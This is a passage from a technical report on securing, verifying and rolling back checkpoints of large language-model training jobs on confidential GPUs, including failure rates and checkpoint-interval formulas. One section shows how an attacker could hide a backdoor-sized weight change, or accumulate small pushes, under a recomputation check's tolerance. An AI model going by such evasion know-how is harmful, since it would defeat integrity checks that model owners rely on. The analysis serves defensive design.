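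ByteDance fixes these orders in advance, which required rewriting some of its GPU code. Zheng and colleagues report that fixing the orders changes the time per step by less than 0.01% and cuts debugging time by 70%. *TAO* (2025) says that removing the randomness slows computation considerably and takes considerable engineering work. The two claims are compatible because ByteDance controls its own machines and software, whereas an outside checker may have a different type of GPU. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) handles that case by rounding intermediate results, so that two types of GPU usually agree, and recording the rounding direction for values close to a boundary.

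The number of GPUs must also match. Zheng and colleagues found that changing this number affected the loss more than a faulty GPU did. If the job in the running example continued on 56 GPUs after losing a machine, a checker who wants an exact match has to rerun that stretch on 56 GPUs. The manifest should therefore record the number of GPUs, how the job divided its work among them, and the software versions.

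### What a tolerance lets through

Without exact arithmetic, the checker has to accept small differences. *SciCheck*, which commits checkpoints to a Merkle tree, measures the difference for one stretch of training as

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖.

Here w is the weights at the start, w′ is the weights the job claims to have reached, and ŵ is the result of the repeat. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. e measures the disagreement between w′ and ŵ relative to the distance the weights moved. *SciCheck* explains that the checker repeats some of their own honest training to see how large e normally gets, and sets the tolerance somewhat above that.

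Any change below the tolerance passes, even a harmful one. Suppose the tolerance is 1% and each of the 70 billion weights typically moves by 0.0001 during a stretch. The total movement, measured as Euclidean distance, is then about 26, so the checker accepts a disagreement of up to 0.26. An attacker could concentrate that disagreement in 100 weights and change each by 0.026, or 260 times as much as usual. It is unclear whether so few weights could carry a useful backdoor, but the test wouldn't rule it out. *TAO* leaves less room for such changes by setting a separate tolerance for each type of operation instead of one for the whole model.

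Small changes can also add up, because the checker starts each stretch from the job's own saved state. A 1% push in the same direction over 60 stretches would pass every check and move the weights by more than half a stretch's worth of training. Small hardware errors can pass in the same way.

Repeating only a few random stretches of the training, as *SciCheck* does, works well against somebody who fakes a large part of it, but is much weaker against a single error. If one stretch out of 60 is bad and the checker repeats six, the chance of finding it is 10%.

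Recomputation can't detect poisoned data, because the repeat run uses the same documents and learns the same backdoor. It also can't detect a compromised program if the checker runs that same program. An independently written program might expose the compromise, but it would also round differently, so the comparison would have to allow for small numerical differences.

### Signatures and the history of a model

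When training ends, the owner usually signs the finished weights. A user can then check that a downloaded model is the one the owner released, which matters because many parties may handle the file before it reaches the user. But the owner signs whatever the training job produced, so a corrupted or poisoned model also gets a valid signature.

In a hash chain, each manifest includes the hashes of the previous manifest, the training program and the data list. An outside auditor who gets the latest hash from the trusted record can follow the chain back to the first save, and would notice if anyone had removed, replaced or reordered a checkpoint. If the signature on the finished model also covers the hash of the last manifest, the auditor can connect the released model to its training history.

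The chain doesn't show that the calculation between two checkpoints was correct. The auditor can check this only by repeating the calculation, which requires the training data and the keys to both checkpoints. If the owner doesn't want to hand those over, the auditor's program can run in its own attested environment and reveal only whether the results match.

The chain is most useful after somebody has found a problem. If an owner learns that a batch of documents was malicious, they can use the chain to find which checkpoints came after it and which released models descend from those checkpoints.

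### Going back without allowing rollback attacks

If the latest checkpoint is bad, the owner has to return to an earlier one. A strict counter blocks this because it can't distinguish a repair from a rollback attack. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, by Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, describes Rebound, a system they built that permits authorised rollback.

They first explain why it isn't enough for the counter to protect only the current state while a separate tool keeps a list of old checkpoints on ordinary storage. Each version of the list carries a seal, a signature that includes the counter's value at the time. Suppose the owner discovers on Wednesday that Monday's checkpoints contain a backdoor and removes them from the list. On Friday the owner needs to go back to an old checkpoint for some other reason, and the attacker supplies Tuesday's list with Tuesday's seal. Both are authentic,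 and the tool has to accept an old seal because it is looking for old data. Monday's checkpoints appear on Tuesday's list as approved, so the owner may choose one.

Rebound instead checks everything, including history, against the newest seal. A small trusted program, the reference monitor, handles every change. It keeps three Merkle trees that can only grow, which cover all versions of the data, named recovery points, and a log of who did what and why. It hashes the three roots together,

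R = Hash(H_versions ‖ H_snapshots ‖ H_log),

and seals R with the current counter value. Tuesday's list doesn't match Friday's R, so the monitor rejects it.

A rollback then works like this:

1. The monitor logs the request, including who made it and the reason.
2. It checks the owner's policy, such as whether enough people have approved.
3. It confirms that the requested version is in the tree under the current R and that nobody has withdrawn it.
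4. It adds a new version with the old contents and a pointer to where they came from.
5. It logs the completed action, seals the new R with the next counter value and raises the counter.

The counter never goes down. Restoring the contents of version 39 at version 46 creates version 47, and an auditor can see from the pointer that this was a rollback. If the machine crashes partway through, the monitor raises the counter by two during recovery, as Ariadne does, so an attacker can't use a half-finished change.

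To withdraw a version, the monitor adds a permanent marker, called a tombstone, instead of deleting the entry. The owner can then delete the version's data to save space, and the log still shows that the version existed and why it was withdrawn. An administrator with permission can still order a harmful rollback, but can't hide it. Burke and colleagues suggest requiring two approvals out of three for sensitive actions, though they leave the choice of policy to the owner. Rebound also trusts the attested programs completely, so it would preserve every checkpoint that a compromised training program wrote.

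Rebound was tested on software releases, not on training. It added less than a second to building and releasing two small programs. For the database SQLite, it added about ten seconds to a process that took 220 seconds without it. Rolling back took about 20 seconds, of which Rebound accounted for less than one. Each release had 5 to 25 separately tracked items, and an operation took 0.5 to 1 second per item after 100 releases.

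For training, the number of tracked items would matter far more than their size, because Rebound handles only hashes. Registering one manifest per save in the running example would take about a second every half hour. Registering all 64 shards separately would take about a minute per save, and all 200,000 chunks more than two days. A month of saves would also build a longer history than the tests covered, although the time per operation grew slowly with history length.

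### How many old checkpoints to keep

Authorised rollback is useful only if a good checkpoint still exists. Zheng and colleagues estimate how many bad checkpoints accumulate before anyone notices a fault. If a defective GPU visibly disturbs the loss in 1% of steps, the job typically runs for 100 steps before the first visible disturbance and spoils about one checkpoint. At 0.01%, it runs for 10,000 steps and spoils ten or more. The job in the running example saves more often, so it would write 100 checkpoints in 10,000 steps, which take 50 hours.

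That is only an average. If each step has the same chance p of revealing the fault, the chance that it stays hidden for more than L steps is about e^(−pL). For p = 0.01%, a history of 10,000 steps would be too short 37% of the time, and a week of history (33,600 steps) 3.5% of the time.

Keeping every save for a week would mean 336 checkpoints and 282 decimal TB. Keeping only the last eight saves, plus one save every four hours for the rest of the week, would reduce this to 49 checkpoints and about 41 TB, but a rollback could then repeat up to four more hours of training. Keeping one checkpoint a week for the whole run is also worthwhile, because somebody may discover poisoned data months later.

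This conflicts with the advice to destroy old keys quickly in case an attacker forges attestation. Old checkpoints don't need to be available immediately, so the owner can keep their keys offline and give the broker only the keys to the few most recent checkpoints.

### An error at step 40,000

Suppose the running example follows this plan, uses deterministic arithmetic, and keeps the save from every 800th step. During step 40,000, a faulty GPU miscalculates some of the keys in one attention layer. The loss barely moves. The job continues for 30 hours and commits 61 bad checkpoints, from step 40,000 to step 46,000. At step 46,000, a scheduled test shows that the model has become worse at long documents. It did well on the same test at step 38,400.

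The owner doesn't know when the error happened, or even whether it was a hardware error. The work could go like this:

1. The owner stops the job and pauses the deletion of old checkpoints.
2. Two people approve a return to step 38,400, and the trusted record adds it as a new version with a pointer to the old one.
3. The job restarts on eight replacement machines, because any of the old GPUs could be the faulty one. The broker releases the key for the checkpoint from step 38,400.
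4. Training continues from there with the same data. At each step for which an old checkpoint still exists, the job compares its digests with the old ones.
5. The digests match at step 39,200 and differ at step 40,000. The error therefore happened somewhere in those 800 steps.
6. The owner withdraws the 15 old checkpoints that remain from step 40,000 onwards. The new run is already past the error, so it simply carries on.

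In step 4, a match clears a checkpoint only if the repeat started from a good one. Testing a stretch in the middle, for example from training step 43,200 to 44,000, would save time, but that stretch would match perfectly because the old job calculated it correctly from a state that was already wrong.

Getting back to step 46,000 takes 7,600 steps, which is 38 hours or 2,432 GPU-hours. If the owner had kept every save and known exactly which step was bad, the job could have restarted from step 39,900 and needed 1,952 GPU-hours. Replaying the bad step immediately would have taken 18 seconds, but someone would have had to notice something suspicious at the time.

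The weights, optimizer state, data position and the random-number state for training all go back to step 38,400. The record's version number and the restart number go up, and each save still gets a new key. Any privacy budget keeps its value from step 46,000, because returning to an earlier checkpoint doesn't take back results the job has already released. The list of excluded documents must also stay current.

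If poisoned documents had been the cause, the digests would have kept matching up to step 46,000. The owner would then have to find the documents some other way, exclude them, and go back to a checkpoint from before the job first read them. The new run should differ from the old one from the first excluded document onwards, so comparing their digests could no longer reveal a hardware error.

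## The cost of protection and the checkpoint interval

The job in the running example saves a checkpoint every half hour, so an ordinary crash loses up to half an hour of training. Saving more often would reduce that loss, but each save stalls training, and trusted hardware makes the stall longer. The best interval depends on how long each stall lasts and how often the job fails.

### The Young interval

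Let C be the time that training stalls for each checkpoint, M the mean time between failures, and T the time between checkpoints. The stalls take up a fraction C/T of the run. A failure is equally likely at any moment between two saves, so it destroys T/2 of work on average, and this happens once every M. The fraction of time wasted is therefore

W(T) = C/T + T/(2M).

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The slope, −C/T² + 1/(2M), is zero at

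T = √(2CM).

John Young published this formula in 1974. At the Young interval the two kinds of waste are equal, and together they come to √(2C/M).

The formula is still in use. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which describes a trillion-weight language model called Ling-1T, derives it using the number of failures per day and reports an interval of 48 minutes. The formula gives this interval for, for example, a stall of 48 seconds per checkpoint and one failure a day.

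Missing the best interval by a little costs almost nothing. An interval k times too long or too short multiplies the waste by (k + 1/k)/2, which is 1.25 for a factor of two and 1.67 for a factor of three. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives a real case. Lablup, which makes software for managing GPU clusters, analysed training on 480 NVIDIA B200 GPUs that failed every 56.2 hours on average. With an estimated stall of 18 seconds, the formula gives 45 minutes. For most of the run the job saved only every 134 minutes, which wasted about 2.2% of its time instead of 1.3%. (Lablup estimated the stall from the length of bursts of storage traffic, so the real one may have been shorter.)

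The formula assumes that failures occur at a constant rate, however long the job has been running. It also assumes that C is much shorter than T and T much shorter than M, that every save is usable, and that nothing fails during a save or a restart. It omits restart time because each failure adds the same restart time whatever the interval.

Lablup's failures didn't quite fit the first assumption. Operators sometimes stopped the job a few minutes after a save, when little work would be lost, while some unexpected failures lost two to three hours of work. But the average loss was 0.98 hours, close to half the usual interval.

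John Daly refined the formula in 2006 for jobs that fail often. If failures are random, completing a stretch of training and its save takes M(e^((T+C)/M) − 1) on average, counting failed attempts but not restarts. Dividing this by T and minimising gives the condition

e^((T+C)/M) · (1 − T/M) = 1,

which has no simple solution. Daly's approximation, for C below 2M, is

T = √(2CM) · [1 + ⅓√(C/(2M)) + (1/9)(C/(2M))] − C,

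where T now counts only the training between two saves. For short stalls this is Young's interval minus two thirds of C, a difference of seconds. With a stall of 156 seconds and a failure every 18 minutes, it reduces the interval from 9.7 minutes to 8.0.

### Failure rates

The best-known count of interruptions comes from Meta's training of Llama 3, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, according to NVIDIA. That is one interruption every 3.1 hours, or one per 51,000 GPU-hours.

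If GPUs fail independently, M is inversely proportional to their number. *SPARe* (2026) cites measurements at Meta that confirm this for jobs with more than 32 GPUs. At Llama 3's failure rate, the running example would fail on average once every 790 hours, or 33 days, so a 30-day run would have about a 60% chance of at least one failure.

Newer failure rates differ by a factor of ten. Kokolis and colleagues (2025) studied about 150 million GPU-hours on Meta's older A100 GPUs and, according to *GPUAlert* (2026), found a mean time to first failure of about 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. It also gives a figure of one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs.

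| Job | Time between failures | GPU-hours per failure | Scaled to 64 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 3.1 hours | 51,000 | 790 hours |
| Meta's A100 clusters, 1,024 GPUs | 7.9 hours | 8,100 | 126 hours |
| Lablup, 480 GPUs | 56.2 hours | 27,000 | 420 hours |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000 GPUs | 2.6 hours | 83,000 | 1,300 hours |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 30,000 | 470 hours |

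The fourth row assumes eight GPUs per server. At its rate, 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 50 minutes, not every 18. Salpekar and colleagues describe the 18-minute figure as an estimate in one place and as production data in another. The rows also count different things. Lablup's figure covers every abnormal end of a run, including some that operators caused, while Meta had already removed many malfunctioning GPUs from the 32,000-GPU job.

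None of these jobs is reported to have used confidential mode, which can cause additional failures, such as the crash on Hopper when a copy engine runs out of nonces. An owner should therefore measure M on their own job. A rough estimate is enough because the interval T scales with the square root of M, so a tenfold error in M changes T by a factor of 3.2.

### Snapshot and write

A save has two stages. The snapshot copies the state out of GPU memory, and the write encrypts it and puts it in durable storage. In a blocking save, training waits for both. In NVIDIA's example, writing 782 GB to shared storage at 5 GB per second takes 156 seconds, and the GPUs sit idle throughout.

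An asynchronous save lets training continue after the snapshot while the CPU does the write in the background, so C shrinks to the time the snapshot takes. *Checkmate*, by Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, explains that C can shrink further because the weights and optimizer state change only at the end of each training step. A program can copy them during the rest of the step while the GPU keeps working.

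The write still has to finish before the next save begins, or unfinished copies pile up in memory. At 5 GB per second, the job in the running example can't save more than once every 156 seconds, however briefly each save stalls training.

Copying also competes with training for the link between GPU and CPU. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-weight model on four machines and saved after every step. Blocking saves made training 9.5 times slower and asynchronous saves 8.45 times slower. PyTorch's distributed version, which splits the checkpoint between machines, still made it 3.5 times slower. *FFTrainer* (2025) similarly reports that steps took seven times as long when an asynchronous save ran in a background thread. The running example saves only once every 100 steps, so saving would slow it far less.

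At the optimal checkpoint interval, the waste is √(2C/M), so only shorter stalls (smaller C) or fewer failures (larger M) can reduce it further. *GoCkpt* (2025) makes this argument and identifies the time lost to each checkpoint, rather than the interval, as the bottleneck. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes a 77% cut in the stall, which would reduce waste by about half for a job that shortens its interval to match.

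### Training and copying on Blackwell

Confidential mode slows both training and the snapshot. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential AI, which sells confidential computing, so they have an interest in reporting small slowdowns. But their method is careful, because they ran each job with and without protection on the same machine, which had eight B200 GPUs and an Intel processor with TDX.

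| Model | Step time, unprotected | Step time, protected | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 43 billion weights, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |
| 41 billion weights, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each piece of text. Asad and Grunseid summarise the training overhead as 10 to 13%, excluding the last row. They attribute all of it to encrypting the traffic between GPUs, and found that the arithmetic ran at full speed. They didn't test traffic between machines, so the overhead could be higher in the running example, which has eight machines.

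In tests on a single protected GPU, the speed of data transfers between the GPU and the CPU rose from 0.13 GB per second for 4 KB transfers to 9.6 GB per second for 64 MB transfers. A training program should therefore combine small tensors into large blocks before copying them. Copying out of the GPU stayed close to 10 GB per second with anywhere from one to 16 CPU threads, because each GPU's encrypted session runs on one core. Eight GPUs can probably copy in parallel if each has a core to itself.

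The same study also includes a much worse result, in which copies from the CPU to the GPU ran at 3.5 GB per second with protection and 51.6 without. Asad and Grunseid don't describe this test or explain why it differs from the first. The result appears beside their multi-GPU results, and they found elsewhere that sending a command to a GPU takes longer when eight GPUs share a confidential machine, which may be part of the reason. They report a slowdown of 15 to 19 times across both directions. Copies to the GPU slowed by a factor of about 15, so copies from the GPU, which are needed to save a checkpoint, may run even slower than 3.5 GB per second.

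These slow transfers affect a training job at every checkpoint, because it copies its whole state out of the GPU each time. Asad and Grunseid write that the transfers matter only at load time, because the data then stays on the GPU, which is true of a finished model answering questions. In the running example, each GPU has about 12 GB to copy, which takes roughly 0.24 seconds at the unprotected speed, 1.2 seconds at 10 GB per second, and 3.5 seconds at the lowest speed.

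Running these copies at the same time as computation may also be harder in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid found that when models generated text, confidential mode made the GPU wait for a small copy after every step, and throughput fell by 34 to 39%. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread reduced the loss to under 1% on a single GPU. A checkpointing program may need the same change, though they didn't measure checkpoints.

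### Encrypting and storing inside a confidential virtual machine

Sommer and colleagues measured the write stage using their storage system, CVM-Store, on AMD servers with one fast solid-state drive and no GPU. The table gives speeds inside a confidential virtual machine and how long one machine's share of the running example, 98 GiB (105 GB), would take to write at each speed.

| Operation | Speed | Time for 105 decimal GB |
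|---|---|---|
| AES-256-GCM | 4.2 GB/s | 25 s |
| AES-256-XTS, no tag | 7.8 GB/s | 14 s |
| AEGIS-128X4, with tag | 26.4 GB/s | 4 s |
| SHA-256 hash | 1.0 GB/s | 104 s |

These appear to be speeds for a single core, so a server with dozens of cores can do the work much faster. Newer processors are also faster. Asad and Grunseid give a limit of 13.9 GB per second for AES-GCM on one core of their Intel machine. AEGIS-128X4 is a newer cipher, unrelated to the AEGIS program that detects faulty GPUs. It isn't a NIST standard, so some companies can't use it.

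Hashing takes four times as long as AES-GCM encryption. The running example's manifest design requires a SHA-256 hash of every chunk, so hashing would be its slowest calculation. CVM-Store avoids hashing every chunk by building its Merkle tree from the authentication tags, but these tags don't protect against insiders who have the key.

CVM-Store encrypts one block while the drive is still writing the previous one. Encryption was active for more than half of the running time, yet all the protection together made reading and writing 256 GB only 0.4 to 0.9% slower. When Sommer and colleagues made the system finish encrypting before it wrote, the same work took 70 to 76% longer. Replacing AEGIS with AES-GCM added 19 to 21%, because the cipher could no longer keep up with the drive. The eight machines in the running example write over a shared network at 5 GB per second in total, so each needs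 to encrypt only about 0.6 GB per second, which even AES-GCM can do on one core.

Sommer and colleagues simulated the trusted counter as a service with a five-millisecond round trip. Contacting it after every operation slowed their workloads by 7.3 to 9.7%. Grouping operations into epochs of up to 281 milliseconds reduced the slowdown to about 2.5% for files and logs. A training job contacts the counter once per save, so if it saved every half hour, the same five-millisecond delay would slow training by 0.0003%.

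The tests also included saving a real training checkpoint, for an 8-billion-weight Llama model. It was 105 GB, which happens to be the size of one machine's share in the running example. CVM-Store saved it at about 6.5 GB per second, as fast as unencrypted ext4, Linux's ordinary file system. Rollbaccine reached 5.6 GB per second. At CVM-Store's speed, each machine in the example could write its share to a local drive in 16 seconds. But a local drive is lost with its machine, so the job would still need to copy the files elsewhere.

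Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the whole path from a confidential GPU to encrypted storage. The two studies suggest that the snapshot will be harder to speed up than the write, because the snapshot depends on one core per GPU and on NVIDIA's driver, while the owner can buy more cores and drives for the write.

### The interval for 64 GPUs

With M at 790 hours, the running example's figures are:

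| How the job saves | Stall | Best interval | Waste at best interval | Waste at 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous, unprotected | 0.24 s | 20 minutes | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| Asynchronous, 10 GB/s | 1.2 s | 44 minutes | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| Asynchronous, 3.5 GB/s | 3.5 s | 74 minutes | 0.16% | 0.23% |
| Blocking write, 5 GB/s | 156 s | 8.3 hours | 1.0% | 8.7% |

A checkpoint interval of half an hour is reasonable in the first three rows. It is shorter than the formula recommends for a protected job, but the difference is less than a tenth of a percent. At the failure rate of Meta's A100 clusters, the best interval for a 3.5-second stall would be exactly half an hour.

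Over 30 days the job saves 1,440 times. Even at 3.5 GB per second, the slower copying adds only 78 minutes in total, while a confidential-mode overhead of 10 to 13% on training itself would add three to four days. For a job of this size, protecting the checkpoints therefore adds very little time beyond the overhead of running in confidential mode. Asynchronous saving matters far more than the speed of the encrypted link, because a blocking save every half hour would waste 8.7% of the run.

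### The interval for a large cluster

Suppose the owner trains the same model on 16,384 GPUs, arranged as 256 groups of 64. Each group holds the full state and works on different data, and the groups combine their gradients at every step. M falls to 3.1 hours. If one group saves while the others wait, the stalls are the same as before:

| Stall | Best interval | Waste at best interval |
|---|---|---|
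| 0.24 s | 73 seconds | 0.7% |
| 1.2 s | 2.7 minutes | 1.5% |
| 3.5 s | 4.7 minutes | 2.5% |
| 156 s | 31 minutes | 17% |

Slow copying now wastes nearly 2% of the run, equivalent to losing about 300 GPUs. Keeping the half-hour interval with a 3.5-second stall would waste 8.3%, almost all of it in repeated work. Storage speed also limits how often checkpoints can be saved. The 73-second interval in the first row requires nearly 11 GB per second, so it isn't possible with storage that writes 5 GB per second.

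Because all 256 groups hold the same state, they can split the work of saving it. Each GPU then copies only 48 MB, which takes 14 milliseconds at 3.5 GB per second. In practice, coordinating thousands of machines would probably take longer than the copy.

In the largest clusters, restarting takes more time than repeating lost work. Salpekar and colleagues found that recovery on 100,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes, even after much optimisation. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute recovery leaves at most 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time, whatever the checkpoint interval. *SPARe* notes that Young's and Daly's formulas suit jobs that lose most of their time to repeated work, and gives a different optimum for jobs that lose it to restarts.

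Protection adds a little time to each restart. Sommer and colleagues measured 188 milliseconds to attest one confidential virtual machine and deliver its keys, though their machine had no GPUs to attest. Copying 12 GB back to each GPU takes another 1.2 to 3.5 seconds. By comparison, Lablup's unprotected job took a median of 31 minutes to load its checkpoint and data.

### An encrypted mirror in persistent memory

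Some systems save checkpoints with so little overhead that a job can save one after every step, but each either adds something to the trusted part of the system or relies on hardware that confidential mode doesn't support.

*Plinius* (Yuhala, Felber and colleagues, 2021) trains a model inside an SGX enclave and keeps a mirror copy of it in persistent memory, which sits beside ordinary memory but keeps its contents when the power fails. After each step, the enclave encrypts every layer with AES-GCM and writes it to the mirror. Persistent memory holds two versions of the mirror, so if the machine crashes while updating one, the other is still complete.

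On a server with real persistent memory but simulated SGX, Plinius saved models 3.2 times faster than writing encrypted checkpoints to a solid-state drive, and restored them 3.7 times faster. On a server with real SGX but simulated persistent memory, encryption took 66% of the saving time for small models and 92% for models too big for the enclave's 93.5 MB of protected memory. Yuhala and colleagues crashed a training run nine times, and its loss curve nearly matched that of a run without crashes.

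The models were small networks that recognise handwritten digits, so these speeds are weak evidence for how a job with 98 GB per machine would perform. Plinius puts 15,900 lines of code inside the enclave, including the library that manages the persistent memory. Its stated goals are secrecy and integrity but not freshness, so the host could restore an older mirror. The mirror is also stored on one machine and can't be reached if that machine fails. Intel has since stopped making the persistent memory that Plinius used.

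### Copies in other machines' memory

A job can also keep each machine's latest checkpoint in another machine's CPU memory. Gemini, a research system unrelated to Google's models, sends these copies whenever the network has spare capacity. When Bhardwaj and colleagues made Gemini save after every step, training slowed by a factor of up to 3.47. Gemini relies on GPUDirect RDMA, which confidential mode blocks, so a protected version would have to send all the data through the CPU to be encrypted.

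Keeping a checkpoint copy on other machines in the job adds relatively little to the trusted part, because those machines have already attested and run the same program. They can hold the copy in private memory without encrypting it again, and they can keep track of which copy is the latest while they are running. The program still needs extra code to receive and return copies, and the connections between the machines need encryption.

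Copies in memory don't survive a power cut to all eight machines, so the job still needs stored checkpoints. If it copies to memory every two minutes but to storage every four hours, it loses about a minute of training on average when one machine fails at random, but it can lose four hours in a deliberate power cut. The trusted record needs to keep a separate entry for the latest stored checkpoint, so that the job can load it after a power cut.

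Jobs with several identical groups don't need extra copies, because a replacement group can fetch the current state directly from the GPUs of a healthy one. Salpekar and colleagues did this with 98,000 GPUs while the other groups kept training, which reduced the stall for each failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised effective training time from 44% to 80%. The running example has only one group of 64 GPUs, so if one fails, no other GPU has its state.

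### Rebuilding the state from gradients

Checkmate, built by Bhardwaj and colleagues, maintains checkpoints without taking snapshots. When groups of GPUs train identical copies of a model, they already send their gradients over the network at every step. A programmable network switch sends a second copy of the final gradients to a few CPU-only "shadow" machines. These machines apply the same weight updates as the GPUs, so they always hold the latest weights and optimizer state.

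In tests with 12 A100 GPUs and up to four shadow machines, training ran as fast as it did without checkpoints. On average, a failure loses half a step of work. For a job the size of Llama 3, Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that 128 shadow machines would be enough and, with the extra network equipment, would cost about as much as seven GPU servers.

On hostile infrastructure, this design would greatly enlarge the trusted part of the system. The shadow machines hold the complete model in plaintext, so each would have to be a confidential virtual machine that attests before it receives any gradients. The published design also sends gradients unencrypted. Ordinary encrypted connections use a separate key for each pair of machines, so the shadow machines couldn't decrypt traffic that a switch copied to them. The training and shadow machines would have to share a group key instead. Every gradient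 would also need an authentication tag and a sequence number, because a single missing or altered update would make all later shadow states wrong.

The running example couldn't use the current version of Checkmate, which needs groups with identical copies. Bhardwaj and colleagues leave support for fully divided state to future work. Checkmate also needs control of the network switches, which cloud customers don't have. Like copies in peers' memory, the shadow state disappears in a power cut unless the shadow machines also write it to storage.

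### Compression before encryption

Compressing the state shortens both the snapshot and the write. NVIDIA reports that its compression library shrinks a full checkpoint by a factor of about 1.18 without losing information. The 16-bit weights compress by a factor of almost 1.5, but the optimizer state, which takes up most of the space, compresses by less than 1.1. The 782 GB checkpoint shrinks to 663 GB, and the blocking write takes 133 seconds instead of 156.

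Compressing on the GPU is especially useful in confidential mode, because the data must then cross a slow encrypted link. The library handles roughly 200 GB per second, so compressing one GPU's 12 GB takes about 0.06 seconds. With the link running at 3.5 GB per second, compression would shorten the copy from 3.5 seconds to about 3.0.

A job that saves just after an update doesn't need to store the gradients, and leaving them out saves slightly more space than compression does. Omitting them also reveals nothing through file sizes and needs no extra code. Doing both would reduce the checkpoint to about 570 GB. If the job uses compression, the loader should check each chunk's tag before decompressing it. Decompression code is complicated enough to contain exploitable bugs, and checking first prevents data altered by an attacker from reaching it.

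### Lost work, rollback exposure and stored copies

The Young interval applies to random failures, but an attacker can choose when to crash the job. A crash just before a save destroys a whole interval of work, while a random crash destroys half on average. If such attacks come once every A on average, and other failures are rare, the waste is C/T + T/A and the best interval is √(CA). With one attack a day and a stall of 3.5 seconds, the best interval is about nine minutes. The stalls would then take up 0.6% of the run, a modest overhead if the owner has reason to expect sabotage.

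| Interval | Saves in 30 days | Most that one crash can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| 18 seconds (every step) | 144,000 | 0.3 GPU-hours |
| 5 minutes | 8,640 | 5 GPU-hours |
| 30 minutes | 1,440 | 32 GPU-hours |
| 74 minutes | about 580 | 79 GPU-hours |
| 8.3 hours | about 87 | 530 GPU-hours |

If the job updates the trusted record after every save, the last column also shows the most work a rollback can discard. Asynchronous saving raises this limit slightly, by up to 2.8 GPU-hours for a 156-second write, because a checkpoint isn't usable until its write has finished. Without a trusted record, saving more often doesn't protect against rollback.

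Frequent saves have another security benefit: the owner doesn't have to wait as long for a committed checkpoint that includes a new instruction.

The device that holds the trusted record can also limit how often the job saves. A TPM lasts for years at one save every half hour, but it would wear out in about 21 days if the job saved after every 18-second step. A server on the owner's premises has no such limit.

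A job can save more often without having more checkpoints to protect. The retention plan for the running example keeps the last eight saves, which cover four hours at the half-hour interval but only 40 minutes at a five-minute interval. Covering four hours at the shorter interval would take 48 checkpoints, or about 40 decimal TB. The job can instead keep one save from each half hour and delete the others, along with their keys, once the trusted record contains a newer save.
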